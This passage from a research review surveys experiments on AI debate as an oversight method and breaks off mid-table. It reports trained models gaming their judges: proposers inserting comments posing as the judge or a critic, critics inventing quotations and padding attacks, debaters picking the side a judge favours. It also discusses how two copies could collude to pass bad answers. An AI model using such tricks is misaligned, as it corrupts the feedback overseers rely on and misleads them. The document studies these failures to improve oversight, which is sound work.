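The team blames the rules for the false attacks. The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and it always speaks last. Possible fixes include penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that an attack is spurious, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time.

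### Selection as a substitute for training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first results on debate in 2026, mainly studied whether the critic needs training at all. The group used best-of-N selection to imitate the effects of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution was right.

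From this pool, the researchers could calculate how a proposer would behave if it chose the best of n solutions while its critic chose the best of m critiques. They first gave each solution the average score it would receive against the critic's chosen critiques, then ranked the solutions by that score. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom out of N, best-of-n picks it with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

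Choosing at random from 50 solutions picks the top-ranked one 2% of the time, while best-of-10 picks it 18% of the time. A wrong solution that looks convincing on its own will fall in the ranking if critics can show that it is wrong.

This method is cheap only compared with training a frontier model. Generating the arguments cost about $500 per question, while the MATS team estimated about $250 for an entire training run with its smaller model. But the method lets researchers vary the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately.

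The group tested 28 questions drawn from programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but be right less often. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but made results worse on the Lean proofs. Letting the proposer think longer also worked better than debate on those proofs.

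On average, a critic optimised by selecting its most damaging critique did about as well as one that only followed its prompt. This fits poorly with the original proposal, which relies on two opponents forcing each other to improve. But the estimates become noisy under strong selection, and the researchers say they cannot rule out a small benefit. One of them later reported that extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged over them, and that choosing the harshest critique added little except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

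One of the group's examples shows both the value of a strong critique and the limits of the judge. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. For a central point with two neighbours, the program's formula gives 6. One critic also arrived at 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic arrived at 4, and the judge lowered that to zero. The true value is 5, because the first step from the centre reaches one neighbour and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The judge was therefore right to reject the program, but the critique that convinced it also contained an error.

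### Maths training at Google DeepMind

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the strongest evidence so far that debate can improve training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model rates the answers instead of a person. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in the ratings.

The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on unpublished problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team did not train. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The team used correct answers to measure progress but not to reward the debaters.

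In the baseline, the judge sees the problem and the proposer's solution. In debate, it also sees a short critique. A third format adds a rebuttal from the proposer. The proposer and critic can both reason privately before they write. The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each exchange, so if six favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The team measured the judge's reliability by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses:

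MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. FP and TN are the same counts for wrong solutions. The invented figures below, for 100 solutions of which 70 are correct, show how the measure exposes reward hacking.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
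|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 87% | 0.69 |
| After hacking | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

The reward has risen by more than a third, although the solutions are no better. Accuracy still looks respectable because most solutions are right, but the low MCC means the verdicts now carry little information about which solutions are right.

This is roughly what happened in the baseline. The reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems not used in training.

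| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on correct answers serves as an approximate ceiling. Using the unrounded figures, debate closed

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

of the gap. This percentage is rough. Debate's own figure has a margin of error of about one point, which alone would allow anything from roughly a quarter to two thirds. The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, and the ceiling comes from a single run.

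The team considers the lasting accuracy more important than the extra two points, and that seems right. When nobody knows the correct answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does no damage if they train too long.

Slower learning may account for some of this stability. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate but reports no baseline at that lower rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. But matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that both had stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, so ending the run too soon would not alone explain why accuracy held up.

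### What the players learned

When trained without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in its solutions written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

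Proposers trained against a critic did not learn to impersonate anyone, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Critics learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge, and to quibble about wording, which rarely did. The usual prompt told critics to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. They often did so at first but rarely did late in training, because confirming a solution earned no reward. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

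The same thing happened when the team told the proposer to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first but learned during training to ignore the instruction, and it eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as without the instruction. The team says this is a mild test. Overriding a prompt is probably much easier than removing a dishonest habit acquired in training.

To test a less capable overseer, the team stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, reward hacking set in faster, and a critique alone protected the judge much less than before. The weakened judge remained most reliable when the proposer could rebut the critique. With the rebuttal, its MCC started lower than the standard judge's had with a critique alone, but fell at a similar rate, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the standard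 judge. The rebuttal had not helped the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues also found almost no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train their models.

The arguments were poor. Against the weakened judge, critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Proposers replied with accusations of their own, in bold type and capital letters. The extra round still improved the judge's verdicts, so a debate can provide a useful reward even when neither player argues honestly.

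The DeepMind researchers deliberately accept some dishonesty from the critic, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers that withstand its attacks. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they explain that they would discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first response. They want the critic to attack every solution as hard as possible, like a lawyer who argues a case regardless of its merits.

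### Word limits and the judge's weaknesses

Past a certain point, the critic's lies ruin the training. In early experiments without word limits, critics wrote longer and longer attacks, won almost every debate and caused the proposer's accuracy to collapse. The judge was biased towards long arguments. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critics for exceeding the limit. All three limits worked, although critics became more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated. The team now thinks critics will hack the judge unless something restrains them.

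A word limit is a crude remedy because it also restricts honest criticism. A subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and the solution has no word limit. Better judges might make the limit unnecessary, but the team has not shown this.

The judge also limits what the critic can learn. In a separate experiment, the team froze the proposer and used the correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Apparently, the critic could recognise many errors that it could not get the judge to accept. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

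Other ways of restraining the proposer worked less well than adding a trained critic. Asking the judge to compare two solutions and requiring solutions in short numbered steps both led to faster reward hacking. In preliminary runs, using a critic that stayed fixed during training worked no better than using no critic. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that a fixed critic is nearly as good as an optimised one.

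The difference between selection and training may explain the conflicting results. Training can reward a trick for working across many questions, which best-of-N cannot do because it selects separately for each question. The DeepMind results suggest that such tricks generalize easily. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the baseline learned to please the judge sooner, and this skill carried over to new problems better than mathematical ability did. A proposer in training may also learn to beat a fixed critic, while a critic that is also learning can adapt. Neither group has tested this explanation directly.

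### Why the two maths results differ

The MATS team reported that judge hacking worsened under debate, but the DeepMind team reported that debate prevented reward hacking. The results disagree partly because DeepMind's main result concerns proposers who get wrong solutions accepted, while the MATS result concerns critics who get right solutions rejected. The experiments also differed in several ways that affect the critic.

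| | MATS team | DeepMind team |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability at the start | Considerable room for improvement |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens (word fragments) | No comparable limit |
| Length of a critique | At most 768 tokens, or over 500 words | At most 50 to 150 words |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning |

The DeepMind team emphasises the first two differences. The MATS model could already solve most of its problems before training, and the team had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are right, a critic rarely has a real error to report, so false attacks are its main way to earn a reward. Short reasoning also makes real errors harder to find.

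The length of the critiques is probably at least as important. Without word limits, the DeepMind critics overwhelmed the judge much as the MATS critics had, and accuracy collapsed even though the problems were hard. The judge's ability also matters, since DeepMind's critics started bluffing when the team weakened the judge. Giving the critic the last word cannot explain the difference, because DeepMind's main format did that too. Separating these causes would require changing the problems, the word limits and the judge one at a time.

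### What maths leaves untested

Maths problems have an answer key, which researchers need to detect reward hacking. Developers have little reason to use debate where such a key exists, because they can train on the correct answers. They would need debate for tasks such as open-ended research or summarising a long record of an AI agent's work, where a persuasive but false argument may be much harder to recognise. The DeepMind team suggests studying these tasks with small debaters and a small judge, and using a more powerful judge in place of the answer key. The results would then depend on how trustworthy the more powerful judge is.

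Even within maths, the team measured only whether the final answer was correct. As with the olympiad problems discussed earlier, a critic may point out a real flaw in a solution whose final answer is still correct. The judge must then work out the answer alone, so results on these problems may understate debate's value for tasks where the reasoning itself matters.

These experiments also do not test a model that would rather deceive its overseers than win. The 1 − r reward works only if both copies pursue it. Two copies with a shared aim could agree to let a bad answer through, and the judge would see a debate in which the critic raised no serious objection. The DeepMind researchers plan to begin debate training while models are still unlikely to collude, and to rely on the competing rewards to keep them from learning to do so.

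## Debates on claims where judges already hold beliefs

Judges in the QuALITY experiments had never seen the story, so most began by thinking the two answers about equally likely. An overseer of an AI system will often already have an opinion. If that opinion is wrong, the debate has to change the overseer's mind as well as supply information they lack.

Convincing a judge of an answer is harder if the judge already doubts it, even if the judge weighs evidence perfectly. Suppose the arguments in a debate are four times as likely to come up if answer A is right as if answer B is right. A judge who starts with a 50% probability for A should end at 80%. A judge who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 for A, which the debate raises to 4 to 9, or 31%. Both judges have read the debate correctly, but the second still chooses B.

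People also tend to accept arguments that fit their beliefs and criticize those that don't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In 2019, Irving and Askell worried that debaters would learn to appeal to these biases. A false belief that judges share harms training more than ignorance does, because the judges keep rewarding the same wrong answer.

### People with mainstream and sceptical views

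In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people hold strong opinions. They recruited Americans with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs and asked each to judge several factual claims. Judges heard from either two AI advisors who argued opposite sides or a single consultant, all played by GPT-4o.

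After debates about COVID-19, people judged 70.1% of the claims correctly. Debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across COVID-19 and climate change. The first version of the paper covered only COVID-19 and reported a 10-point lead, so the 4-point lead is presumably for climate change.

On COVID-19 claims, debate led consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 points among sceptics. Neither figure measures how far people moved from their first answers, although the paper's abstract describes the 4.7-point lead as sceptics moving towards accurate views.

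The difference between the two groups may be due to chance. In consultancy, mainstream participants' odds of judging a claim correctly were 0.70 times those of sceptics (95% CI 0.42 to 1.10). In debate, they were 1.10 times those of sceptics (95% CI 0.71 to 1.71). The test of whether the format changed the effect of belief gave p = 0.13. If the pattern is real, debate helped mainstream participants more because they had done worse in consultancy. They may have started with more correct beliefs that a lone consultant defending the wrong answer could talk them out of.

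Rahman and colleagues also found that people were better calibrated after debates and that fewer of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Two language models labelled the advisors' tactics. Both detected conflicting evidence in about two thirds of debates and roughly half of consultancies, and rarely found appeals to emotion.

### Models that imitate the participants

The same team then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o and gave each model judge a persona copied from a participant, including age, education, politics and views on vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. In one condition, the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt to it.

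| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

Debate beat consultancy for every kind of judge, by up to 19 points for the small Qwen model. Rahman and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that models with personas could help supervise frontier AI. But the best scores came from GPT-4o judging debates between copies of itself, so that judge was no weaker than the debaters.

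Higher accuracy alone does not make a model a good substitute for a human judge, because a substitute should give the verdict that the person would have given, including the mistakes. When GPT-4o judged the same debates as the participants, personas made it more accurate but did not raise its agreement with the participants, which was 67.9% without personas and 66.1% with personas. Two judges who are right 77% and 70% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree on about 61% of verdicts. In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

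### Beliefs about little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues picked subjects on which people have only weak opinions. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. Their answers sorted them into those with a correct general belief and those with a mistaken one.

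The next question was narrower and had one true and one false answer. The true answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false answer was that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea was not viable. Somebody who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will lean towards the false answer. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again.

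The debaters had to stay consistent with the matching general statement, so the debater for the false answer had to argue that reliable supersonic flight did not exist. This stopped the two sides from converging on the same position. It probably also made lying harder, because a skilful liar would otherwise have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the history of American policy.

The researchers recruited about 690 people online. They removed those who failed an attention check or rushed, and some others to keep the two belief groups balanced, which left 507. The table covers those who judged alone and answered the same question before and after.

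| Format | General belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Mistaken | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

Overall, debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Nineteen people moved from the wrong answer to the right one after a debate, and four moved the other way. People with mistaken beliefs gained most, though their accuracy remained below the 50% expected from guessing. This is the reverse of the pattern in the COVID-19 study, but these people had more room to improve, and their gain was not significant by itself.

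The debate group's accuracy happened to start well below 50%, which exaggerates its gain. Initially, 54 people were wrong and 38 were right, so 23 people changing their minds at random would have raised accuracy by about four percentage points.

Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered alone before discussing the question with others. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one group (127 people) and by 3.8 points in the other (105 people). Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a margin of error of about five points. The combined results are stronger evidence of a benefit than the single p-value, but the benefit is probably closer to 10 points than 16.

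Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Only 80 people took part in consultancies, and 34 of them changed their answer, in almost equal numbers each way. Debate's gain across the three groups exceeds the change under consultancy by about 13 points, with a margin of error of roughly 15. The study also had no group that read a neutral summary of the facts, so it cannot rule out that people learned from the information in the debates rather than from the debaters challenging each other.

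Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debates, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 and was somewhat predictive of accuracy. Across the debate and discussion experiments, people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants.

### Related questions

If a debate changes someone's mind about a topic in general, it should also help them answer questions on that topic that it didn't cover. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people who read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. For supersonic aircraft, for example, one question was whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit of a debate carries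 over to related questions.

Their test does not support this. The corrected p-value for the comparison with guessing was 1.0, and the confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%. Their 50.6% starting point comes from different questions, so the two figures may differ only because the second set was easier.

The paper also reports that accuracy was almost the same as in the group asked about the question that was debated. However, the confidence interval for that difference extends about 15 points either way, which is nearly as large as the whole benefit found for debate. The data are therefore consistent with the benefit carrying over completely or hardly at all.

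### Eight model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models. Most started with high accuracy, because models usually know about Concorde. So that some judges would start with a mistaken belief, the researchers ran a second version that told each model to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. These are the results for the five commercial models, averaged over the two kinds of assigned belief.

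| Judge | No assigned belief: before / after | Assigned belief: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% / 90.4% | 51.5% / 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% / 96.0% | 52.5% / 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% / 91.3% | 50.3% / 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% / 84.8% | 53.8% / 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% / 78.9% | 52.3% / 50.8% |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points, but not significantly (p = 0.068). With assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to hold the mistaken belief, it was still right only 20% of the time after a debate, up from 4%.

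Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Its accuracy on the debated question rose from 91% to 93% when that belief was correct and fell from 13% to 8% when it was mistaken. These shifts were not statistically significant, but those on related questions were larger and significant. Consultancy moved accuracy towards 50%, from 92% to 75% with the correct belief and from 11% to 21% with the mistaken one. A judge who hears one advisor may simply defer, whereas a debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes.

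This looks like confirmation bias, but the model may only have been following its instructions. These were both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind for good reasons, and a model can follow the first by ignoring the second. The people in the study held their own beliefs rather than assigned ones.

The researchers tried to get round this with three small open models by changing their internal activity directly. They first found a direction v in the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) that distinguishes a persona likely to hold the belief, such as somebody afraid of flying, from the model's ordinary manner. They then kept the activations h from dropping below a threshold τ along that direction:

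h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

The formula leaves h unchanged if it already lies far enough along v, and otherwise adds just enough of v to reach the threshold. Used alone, changing activations worked poorly. The models' first answers matched the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% for a written instruction and 79% for instruction, persona and activation changes together. Whichever method was used, the open models lost between 8 and 11 points on average after reading a debate. With no assigned belief, Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

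Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues' model judges, which could not see the story, had much to gain from debate, whereas the model judges in this study either already knew the answer or had been told to believe the wrong one. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. The open models may have been too weak to follow the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote them. The human result fits this second explanation poorly, because people were presumably the furthest from the debaters in ability and still benefited.

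### Juries and weighted votes

A jury might cancel out some of its members' errors. Carro and colleagues simulated juries by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then working out how each group would have voted. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

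Confidence-weighted voting gave the highest accuracy in the study, but its lead over a simple majority amounts to two groups out of 72. The majority result is also about what arithmetic predicts. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, 58.6% of people were right after the debate. If p is each judge's accuracy and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

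p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which comes to 62.8%. The same formula makes a group worse than its members when p is below one half, which helps to explain the low starting figures and makes the jump look larger.

Discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes under a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. In another condition, each person talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose by three points, which was not statistically significant.

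Among model judges, having three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 vote did not significantly improve accuracy, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Requiring the three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three had been given the correct belief, which should have been the easy cases. When members could keep their own opinions, the only member given the correct belief gave up a right answer more often (25.8%) than the only member given the mistaken belief adopted one (17.7%).

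Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from several models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the gain could have come from either the mix of models or the personas. Copies of one model are likely to share errors, and adding copies does not remove an error they all make.

### Can models stand in for people?

The two studies, whose designs differ in many ways, reached different results for models. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for both people and models. Carro and colleagues found a gain for people but none for most models, so a researcher who had tested debate only on Claude Sonnet 4 would have wrongly concluded that it does not help.

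| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | COVID-19 and climate change | Ten little-known developments |
| People's beliefs | Strong | Weak, with average confidence of about 58 out of 100 |
| Sessions per person | Several | One |
| Debaters | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Model judges | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B | Eight models, including both of these |
| How models acquired beliefs | Personas copied from participants | Mostly a direct instruction about the topic |
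| Main comparison | Debate with consultancy | Answers before and after |

The last row explains part of the disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4 finished two to three points higher after debate than after consultancy, with or without an assigned belief. This lead was not significant, but by the first study's measure it slightly favours debate. It arose because consultancy had done more harm, as debate had not improved on the model's first answers. Debate's 19-point lead with Qwen2.5-7B in the COVID-19 study could likewise owe more to misleading consultants than to helpful debates, since the model's accuracy after consultancy was only about 52%.

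The way models acquired their beliefs probably matters too. GPT-4o with a persona that doubts vaccines can still draw on its knowledge of a particular claim, but an instruction to believe that supersonic aircraft do not exist nearly dictates the answer. Models given a mistaken belief this way began with the matching wrong answer 83% of the time, whereas people's general beliefs matched their first specific answers in only about two thirds of cases. The instructed models therefore held to their beliefs more rigidly than the people they were meant to resemble, while models without instructions had far more knowledge than those people.

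The choice of questions may also have affected the human results. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having an outside expert check them. A well-informed person could dispute one general statement they counted as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Because people's opinions on these topics were so weak, the gain shows that debate can correct a hunch. The evidence that it can correct strongly held beliefs is the smaller and less certain advantage among sceptics in the COVID-19 study.

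## How dishonest debaters win and which aids help judges

Judges can respond to the style of an argument as well as to the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much style matters to human judges. They had language models debate four short detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had blamed most. The judges, who never saw the story, read two openings that laid out the facts, then two arguments and two rebuttals.

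For each story, the researchers generated an ordinary debate and then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to include one of four manipulations. They did this for the true and the false side, in two variants each, which made 64 manipulated debates and four ordinary ones. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
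|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built later speeches around the facts in its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Faulty logic | Relied on a fallacy, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal or forensic-sounding terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Added words and an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

67% of judges chose the first speaker when that speaker used a manipulation, and 50% chose the first speaker when the second speaker used one. The average gain from using a manipulation was 8.6 points, half of that difference. No single manipulation had a significant effect, but only about 75 people saw each one.

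In the ordinary debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker. Manipulation therefore did not visibly help first speakers, but it raised the second speaker's share from 29% to 50%. The 71–29 split is uncertain because only 72 people judged ordinary debates.

Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side. Experience judging or taking part in debates made no reliable difference, and neither did familiarity with the particular manipulation.

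Only 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used the manipulation. This group chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Spotting a trick may help people resist it, but the researchers asked after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. Judges also reported bias in 49% of the ordinary debates, nearly as often as in the manipulated ones (55%).

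In one story, a necklace disappears and marks in the carpet point to the thief. One judge preferred the longer, false case because it stressed that a colonel's baggy suit had large pockets that could hide the necklace. Among the judges who explained their verdict on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. Across all four stories, though, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater as often as other judges did.

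The study has three limitations that matter for debate. First, the researchers screened the manipulated debates with six model judges, keeping a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and regenerating the rest. Without this screening, the manipulations might have swayed people less, although a debater trained to win would go through much heavier selection.

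Second, the researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so they still answered the original argument. The opponent had no chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, and debate relies on such rebuttals.

Third, the study had no condition with a single advisor, who could use the same tricks unopposed. It shows that style can sway people's verdicts, but not that debate is worse than the alternatives. Judges were right only about 52% of the time overall and did no better in the ordinary debates, so these debates helped them little even without manipulation.

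### Length, order and opinion

Model judges similarly favor length. When Khan and colleagues asked the same models for speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer speeches earned higher persuasiveness ratings. Longer debates also made the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, clearly less accurate after the second round, but not GPT-4 Turbo.

Speaking order matters too, but studies disagree about who benefits. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four models debate in turns, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The second speaker won far more than half of the debates in all but one pairing. Liu and colleagues found the reverse with human judges, who were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of their stories and always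 second in the other two, so the gap may come from differences between the stories.

Kenton and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between speaking in turn and writing simultaneously. Speaking order could still bias the results, because a bias that helps the honest side in half of the debates and hurts it in the rest can leave average accuracy unchanged. Simultaneous speeches easily avoid this problem, which is why Carro and colleagues used them in their 2026 experiments.

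The 2025 study also examined debaters' own opinions, using 145 questions without an agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas. It identified each model's opinion by asking each question repeatedly and in different words. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments without being told their writers' opinions, it rated the arguments that went against those opinions as clearer and more relevant.

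The judge's own opinions may explain why sincere debaters had an advantage. In the simultaneous debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters tended to share the judge's views, they would have seemed more persuasive when sincere even if lying did not weaken their arguments. The study could not measure accuracy because the questions had no right answers.

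Debaters who can choose a side may also tell judges what they want to hear. Models were given a description of a judge who disagreed with them and then asked which side they would like to defend. They often picked the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their own opinion when no judge was described. This is a concern when the proposer picks its answer, since a model that knows its overseer's views could choose an answer to match.

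A dishonest debater can win without skill when the honest debater or the judge makes mistakes. Honest debaters often overlook decisive evidence, and critics learn during training to make false attacks that a weak judge accepts. In 26% of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues examined, the honest side did not adequately answer the opponent's arguments. In 25%, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence.

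### Aids for the judge

Researchers have tried several ways to make judges harder to mislead. The table compares their effects on accuracy.

| Aid | People as judges | Models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Checked quotations | Helped readers who could also open the story | Helped |
| Questions from the judge | No effect in debate | No effect or harm in debate |
| Reasoning before the verdict | No direct test | No effect or harm in 2024; later evidence more favourable |
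| A few fact-checks | No direct test | Harm |
| Advisors resolving their disagreement | No direct test | Helped weak judges; slight harm to stronger ones |

Of the aids for judges, checked quotations have the best evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, removing them made the model judge less accurate in both debate and consultancy, so the benefit isn't specific to debate. But quotations suit some questions poorly. In 26% of the failed debates with human judges, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text.

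Letting judges ask questions looked promising after the live debates of 2023, but later tests have not shown a benefit. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, questions did not affect human judges' accuracy and lowered the accuracy of every model judge. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in preliminary runs and dropped the questions.

One explanation is that an opponent already has a reason to raise whatever a good judge would ask about. In consultancy, only the judge can raise these points, and Khan and colleagues' model judges became more accurate in that setting as the number of rounds increased. Consultants became less convincing with each round of questions, whether they were defending the right or wrong answer.

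In tests by Kenton and colleagues in 2024, judges did no better, and sometimes did worse, when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. It became a better judge when trained to give only the right answer, but a worse one when trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Reasoning did help when combined with voting. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose by four points when it reasoned through each debate several times and the majority verdict counted, but the same procedure slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy.

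These judges were much weaker than current models. In 2026, when Google DeepMind researchers stopped a more recent judge from reasoning, the model in training learned to fool it sooner. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of reasoning also matters. Judges who worked through a program themselves gained more from debate than those who summarised the critic's view.

A model may write down evidence and still not use it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of fact-checking rather than debate, models listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. When they ruled firmly one way on mixed evidence, they had usually listed the opposing evidence themselves, though two open-weight models had done so in only 47% and 35% of such cases. Liu and colleagues propose having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before they vote, but they did not test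 this, and the fact-checking result is a reason for caution about it.

### When a few checks do harm

In a 2026 experiment, model judges did worse when they could verify some of the debaters' claims. The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three invented continents, along with 106 questions that required combining several facts. One question was whether a trade blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival.

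Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question for three rounds. Both could read the description, but the judge could not. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. After the debate, the judge could submit a limited number of claims to a checker, which was another copy of Llama 3.3 70B with access to the description. The checker classified each claim as supported by the description, contradicted by it or not addressed in it. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

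| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
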